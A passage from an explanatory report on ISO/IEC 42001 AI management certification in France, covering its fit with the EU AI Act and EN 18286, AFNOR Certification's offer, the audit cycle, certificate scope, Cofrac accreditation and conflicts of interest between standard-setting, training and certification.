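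Pötsch nevertheless considers 42001 a good foundation for the Act's risk and quality management duties. Bisconti and Galisai note that international management standards already contain many of the processes the Act calls for, and argue that European standards should reuse clauses from them where they can. Companies that sell worldwide would then have fewer conflicting rules to follow.

A firm with a working ISO/IEC 42001 system can reuse its internal audits, staff training records, document control and much of its testing for the EU AI Act. It would still have to add what only the Act requires, such as the compliance strategy and the procedure for reporting serious incidents to authorities. I expect the system would save the firm a good deal of time, but the firm should not tell clients that the system makes its software compliant.

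Article 17 does not apply to an employer that buys the ranking software, because the employer is a user, or "deployer" in the Act's terms. Nor does it apply to a company whose AI systems are not high-risk. ISO/IEC 42001 covers both kinds of organization, so it is more useful to them than EN 18286, which offers them little.

Pötsch proposed another way to close the gap, in which Germany's information security agency would write a national standard based on 42001 and including the Act's requirements. EN 18286 has largely superseded this proposal. A national standard could help German companies organize their work, but it could not give them a presumption of conformity.

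### The deadlines after the digital omnibus

The high-risk rules, including Article 17, were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The digital omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, moved the date only days before it arrived:

| Type of high-risk AI system | New date |
| --- | --- |
| Systems in the areas listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, education and law enforcement | 2 December 2027 |
| Systems in products covered by the EU laws in Annex I, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

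Late standards and slow progress in setting up national authorities were among the main reasons for the delay. In November 2025 the Commission proposed that the rules should apply only once standards and other support were ready. The European Union chose fixed dates instead, so the rules will apply even if the standards are late again.

Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a Luxembourg government data sheet from July, lists the standards on risk management, human oversight, cybersecurity, bias and data quality as still in development. EN 18286 took just under a year from the start of its enquiry to its citation. At that pace, a draft would have to be in enquiry by about now to be ready for December 2027.

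CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* describes two exceptional measures from October 2025 to speed up the work. A small group of experts would finish the six most delayed drafts, and a draft that did well in its enquiry could skip the formal vote. If a draft skips the vote, comments from its enquiry have to wait for the next version of the standard. EN 18286 doesn't seem to have skipped it, since CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286* (2026) records a formal vote that closed on 11 June.

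The omnibus also lets all small and medium-sized firms set up a simplified version of the quality system that Article 17 requires. The Act used to give this option only to microenterprises, which have fewer than ten employees. A software company with 60 employees would now normally qualify. These firms' quality systems must still be rigorous enough to make their AI systems comply.

If the firm lawfully sells its ranking software before 2 December 2027, it can keep selling the same version afterwards without meeting the new requirements, until it significantly changes the design. A firm that regularly replaces its model would probably not benefit for long, and one planning a major update for 2028 should start work on Article 17 now.

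## What does AFNOR Certification offer, and what does a certificate show?

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate from AFNOR Certification shows that auditors sampled an organization's records and practices, within a scope the organization chose, and found no serious fault left uncorrected. It does not show that anyone outside the organization tested its AI systems. It is unclear whether AFNOR Certification is accredited by Cofrac for 42001, so a client who needs an accredited certificate should ask before signing.

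### The offer

AFNOR was promoting the certification by spring 2025. In AFNOR's *IA* (2025), a set of slides dated 29 April for an energy conference, staff from its Marseille office present 42001 as suitable for organizations that develop or supply AI and for those that only use it. Both a hospital that buys a diagnostic tool and the company that built it could therefore apply. The auditors check the requirements in clauses 4 to 10 and the controls in the organization's statement of applicability.

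According to the slides, certification brings more trust, traceable AI decisions, early management of risks and greater credibility. The speaker's notes add that a certificate separates organizations that talk about responsible AI from those that can prove it. The claim about traceable decisions is too strong, because an organization can exclude the control on event logs if it justifies doing so.

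Besides certification, AFNOR sells standards, monitoring of new rules, training and introductions to experts, according to its undated brochure *Maîtrisez et sécurisez vos systèmes d’information*. Its AI courses are for quality and sustainability managers, medical device companies and purchasing staff. The brochure also lists guides on measuring AI's environmental impact and on testing people's AI skills. It lists courses that qualify people as auditors or lead implementers for the information security standard ISO/IEC 27001, but none for ISO/IEC 42001.

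Neither the slides nor the brochure gives a launch date, a price, a client's name or the number of 42001 certificates issued.

### From application to renewal

French certifiers follow much the same cycle, because ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for bodies that certify management systems, sets its main stages. LNE, France's national metrology and testing laboratory, describes these stages in *ISO 42001 certification*. The invented firm that sells software for ranking job applicants would go through them as follows.

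The firm first proposes a scope, such as the development and sale of its ranking software, and the certifier plans the audit. In stage 1, the lead auditor reads the firm's documents and judges whether the firm is ready for stage 2, the main audit. The certifier has to put the conclusions in writing, because the client needs a record of any problem that could become a nonconformity in stage 2. Cofrac's *12ème forum Accréditation & Certifications* (2025), a day of talks for certifiers, included the case of an auditor who broke this rule by telling a client only verbally that it was not ready.

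Stage 2 takes place on site. Suppose the auditor finds that the firm released its latest version before running the bias test. If this casts doubt on whether the management system works, it is a major nonconformity, and the certifier must verify the correction before it grants a certificate. If the certifier hasn't verified the correction within six months of the end of stage 2, it has to repeat the stage. For a minor nonconformity, the certifier only needs to accept the firm's plan for fixing it, so a firm can receive a certificate before it has fixed the problem.

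ISO/IEC 17021-1 requires people other than the auditors to make the final decision on certification, and the certifier cannot hand that decision to another organization. At LNE, a project manager presents the file to a committee.

Surveillance audits follow after 12 and 24 months, and a renewal audit after three years. The renewal should be complete before the certificate expires. If the auditor falls ill at the last minute, the certifier has up to six months after expiry to finish the audit and restore the certificate, but it must state that there was a gap. After those six months, it must treat the firm as a new client and carry out at least another stage 2 audit.

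The dates on a certificate don't always cover three years. An ISO/IEC 27001 certificate from AFNOR Certification (2026) for the French company ADVANS Group runs from 21 April 2026 to 11 February 2027, probably because it is a new version issued partway through an existing three-year cycle. Customers should therefore check the expiry date.

### What does the certificate cover?

A certificate can cover much less than the whole company. AFNOR Certification gave the hosting company AURIC / SDV an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate for software and hosting services "réalisées sur des infrastructures internes" (run on its own infrastructure). The certificate lists the site in Metz and version 2 of the statement of applicability. It would give no assurance to a customer whose data AURIC / SDV handled on another company's servers.

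For example, the ISO/IEC 42001 certificate held by AWS, Amazon's cloud business, covers Bedrock, Q Business, Textract and Transcribe, according to AWS News Feed's *AWS successfully completed its first surveillance audit for ISO 42001:2023* (2026). AWS sells other AI services, such as image recognition, that are not on this list. Customers can also use Bedrock to build their own AI applications, and the certificate does not cover how they manage those applications.

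If the ranking firm left its chatbot out of the scope, it could still truthfully advertise ISO/IEC 42001 certification, even though no auditor had looked at the chatbot. LSTI, a French certifier that specializes in cybersecurity, prints the scope on the certificate. Customers need to read the scope, and they should also ask for the statement of applicability, since AFNOR Certification's ISO/IEC 27001 certificates give only that statement's version and date.

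### Who checks the certifier?

Certifiers of AI management systems have two sets of rules to follow. ISO/IEC 17021-1 covers the certification of all management systems, and ISO/IEC 42006, which ISO (2025) published in July 2025, adds rules for certification to ISO/IEC 42001. *BS ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025), from Britain's national standards body, BSI, explains that certifiers' staff need specific competence criteria because this is a new market. Standards on the competence of certification bodies were already one of the six themes in AFNOR's AI roadmap.

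The certifiers' marketing suggests that the concern is reasonable. LNE describes stage 2 of its 42001 audit as a review of the client's "information security management system", and the notes on AFNOR's slides recommend 42001 certification for managing information security. Both organizations probably reused material about ISO/IEC 27001. This doesn't prove anything about their auditors, but a client has good reason to ask what experience the audit team has with AI.

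ISO/IEC 42006 also sets rules for audit time, which largely determines the price. According to LSTI, the calculation starts with the number of people involved in the AI life cycle and the organization's role as provider, producer or user. The certifier then adjusts the time for the number of AI systems, their level of risk and the laws that apply. For the ranking firm, the number of staff who work on the software therefore matters more than its total staff of 60. The rules also make it harder for a certifier to win clients by offering a very short audit.

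AFNOR was promoting its certification about three months before ISO/IEC 42006 came out. AWS must also have obtained its certificate before the standard came out, since its first surveillance audit was in November 2025. Clients with early certificates should ask whether their certifier has since applied the standard's rules.

#### Is AFNOR Certification accredited for ISO/IEC 42001?

Cofrac had 52 accreditations in force for management system certification on 15 November 2025. At its forum that month, it reported 531 decisions on certifiers of all kinds, of which 73 (about one in seven) were unfavourable.

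Accreditation covers only the activities a certifier names in its application, according to Cofrac's *CERT FORM 29* (2026), so accreditation for ISO/IEC 27001 does not automatically extend to ISO/IEC 42001. For example, Apave, an inspection group that lists LSTI among its companies, has a page titled *Cofrac* that describes LSTI's accreditation as covering information security management systems. LSTI says it follows ISO/IEC 42006, but that statement does not show that an accreditor has checked.

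It is unclear whether AFNOR Certification is accredited for ISO/IEC 42001. It doesn't claim accreditation in its slides or brochure, and Cofrac's *Rapport d'activité 2025* (2026) lists three new certification schemes, none of which concerns AI management. But Cofrac could have extended an existing accreditation without listing it as a new scheme, or granted one in 2026. A client can check by asking AFNOR Certification for its Cofrac certificate and the current list of activities it covers.

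Accreditors elsewhere have moved ahead:

- Canada's accreditor approved its first 42001 certifier, MHM Advisory, as Sartoretto (2025), in *Pilot-First Pathway to AI Management Systems Accreditation Readiness*, reported in September 2025.
- BSI (2026) had accreditation from the American, British and Dutch accreditors by March 2026.
- Bureau Veritas, a French company, has accreditation from Italy's Accredia, according to Bureau Veritas' *ISO/IEC 42001 Certification* (2026).

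In the annual report, Cofrac's president describes experts on emerging subjects as potentially scarce and expensive, which may be part of the explanation. Cofrac cannot assess certifiers in a new field without enough of these experts.

A certificate without accreditation can still reflect a careful audit, but no independent body has checked the certifier's work on 42001. Some customers may refuse the certificate for that reason.

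### LNE and LSTI compared with AFNOR Certification

LNE has the strongest published record in testing AI. It reports more than 900 evaluations of AI systems, mainly in language, images and robotics. It also sells a separate certification of the processes for designing, developing, evaluating and maintaining AI, which it recommends combining with 42001. For the ranking firm, whose customers care whether the scores are fair, this may be more useful than a 42001 certificate alone.

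LSTI has worked in information security for over twenty years and supports more than 300 organizations. It would suit a company that wants one certifier for ISO/IEC 27001 and 42001. AFNOR's advantage is that its group covers quality, the environment and energy as well as digital subjects. None of the three publishes a price in its material on 42001, so a company should get quotes for the same scope and compare the number of audit days.

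### How many organizations have a certificate?

The ISO Survey, the usual source for certificate counts, has no figure for ISO/IEC 42001. GlobalSTD's *ISO Survey 2024* (2025) reproduces the results for 16 standards, not including 42001. It lists 1,474,118 certificates for ISO 9001 and 96,709 for ISO/IEC 27001.

The survey shows ISO/IEC 27001 certificates rising by 104% in a year, from 47,291, but this probably reflects a change in how the data were collected more than real growth. The survey's figures come from IAF CertSearch, an international database of accredited certificates. IAF CertSearch (2025) updates its activity charts daily, so it may be the first source of a 42001 count. But Germany's accreditor, DAkkS, does not require certifiers to use the database, and warns in *No obligation to use the IAF CertSearch database* that publishing certificate data there may break accreditation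 law. A total from CertSearch would therefore probably be too low, and it would exclude unaccredited certificates.

### Can one group write, sell, teach and certify a standard?

The AFNOR group helps write 42001, sells the text, offers AI training and certifies organizations against the standard. Its brochure advertises standards, training and certification together and invites companies to join standards committees to influence future standards. Critics can fairly object that the group earns more when a standard is complicated enough to need courses and auditors, and when its customers pass their audits.

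AFNOR is unlikely to have shaped 42001 to create this business, given France's modest role in SC 42. The incentive to pass clients is more worrying. All certifiers have it, because the organizations they audit pay them and can switch to another certifier next time. The AFNOR group could also lose sales of standards and training if a disappointed client left.

AFNOR Certification has been a legally separate company since 14 October 2004, according to INSEE's *Situation au répertoire SIRENE* (2025), an entry in the official business register. In Motherbase's *Providing trust since 1926*, AFNOR distinguishes its standards work, which serves the general interest, from certification, publishing and training, which it describes as competitive activities.

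To protect impartiality, ISO/IEC 17021-1 also bars a certifier, and any company it controls, from advising organizations on how to build their management systems. The certifier may give general training, but the trainer must not offer solutions for a particular client. The certifier also must not carry out internal audits for the clients it certifies. If a related company has advised a client, the standard treats this as a significant threat to impartiality and suggests that the certifier wait at least two years before certifying that client.

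These rules leave some gaps. The outright ban on advice covers companies that the certifier controls, but not its parent. The standard also forbids certifiers to market their audits as linked to a consultancy. AFNOR's brochure comes close to doing this by offering introductions to experts alongside certification, though it doesn't promise that using those experts makes certification easier. AFNOR Certification's certificates also carry AFNOR's web address, so customers may think that the national standards body is vouching for the company.

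AFNOR Certification helps to govern Cofrac, which is awkward because Cofrac supervises it. AFNOR Certification's managing director, Julien Nizri, sits on Cofrac's board as the representative of bodies that certify management systems and people. His influence is limited, since the board listed in the 2025 report has 22 members, including seven from consumer groups, an environmental group and ministries.

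French regulators treat links between certifiers and trainers as a risk in at least one other field, home energy ratings. After repeated fraud there, the government tightened supervision in June 2025, partly to keep certifiers independent of training organizations. Cofrac now has to check those certifiers at least every ten months. By contrast, it is extending the interval between its usual assessments from 15 months to 20 as part of a new risk-based approach.

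Other organizations also combine these roles. BSI publishes standards and certifies against them, and three accreditors have approved its 42001 work. LNE sells certification, mock audits and help with understanding the standard, without AFNOR's separation between parent and subsidiary. A company can avoid much of the problem by buying training and advice from one organization and certification from an unrelated one.

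### Does certification change what organizations do?

It is too early for good evidence on the long-term effects of 42001. The standard is only three years old, so few if any organizations have completed a full certification cycle. AWS had no findings in its first surveillance audit, but we can't tell from this whether Amazon would have managed the four services differently without a certificate. To find out, researchers would need to compare certified companies with similar uncertified ones, before and after certification, on outcomes such as incidents or the results of bias tests.

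Problems with Qualiopi, the French quality certification for training providers, offer indirect evidence. Cofrac found that some certifiers' records could not prove that an audit had taken place. Its assessors saw auditors cut audits short, and data from several certifiers showed the same auditor carrying out different audits on the same dates. Since January 2026, Cofrac has been able to visit certified training providers to check whether the audit reports are accurate.

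Qualiopi is an imperfect comparison for 42001 because it gives training providers access to public money, which creates a stronger motive for fraud than a voluntary AI certificate does. But public money also brings scrutiny from ministries, which 42001 audits do not normally receive. The Qualiopi cases show that a certificate can be issued without a proper audit, and such a certificate is unlikely to have changed how the organization works.
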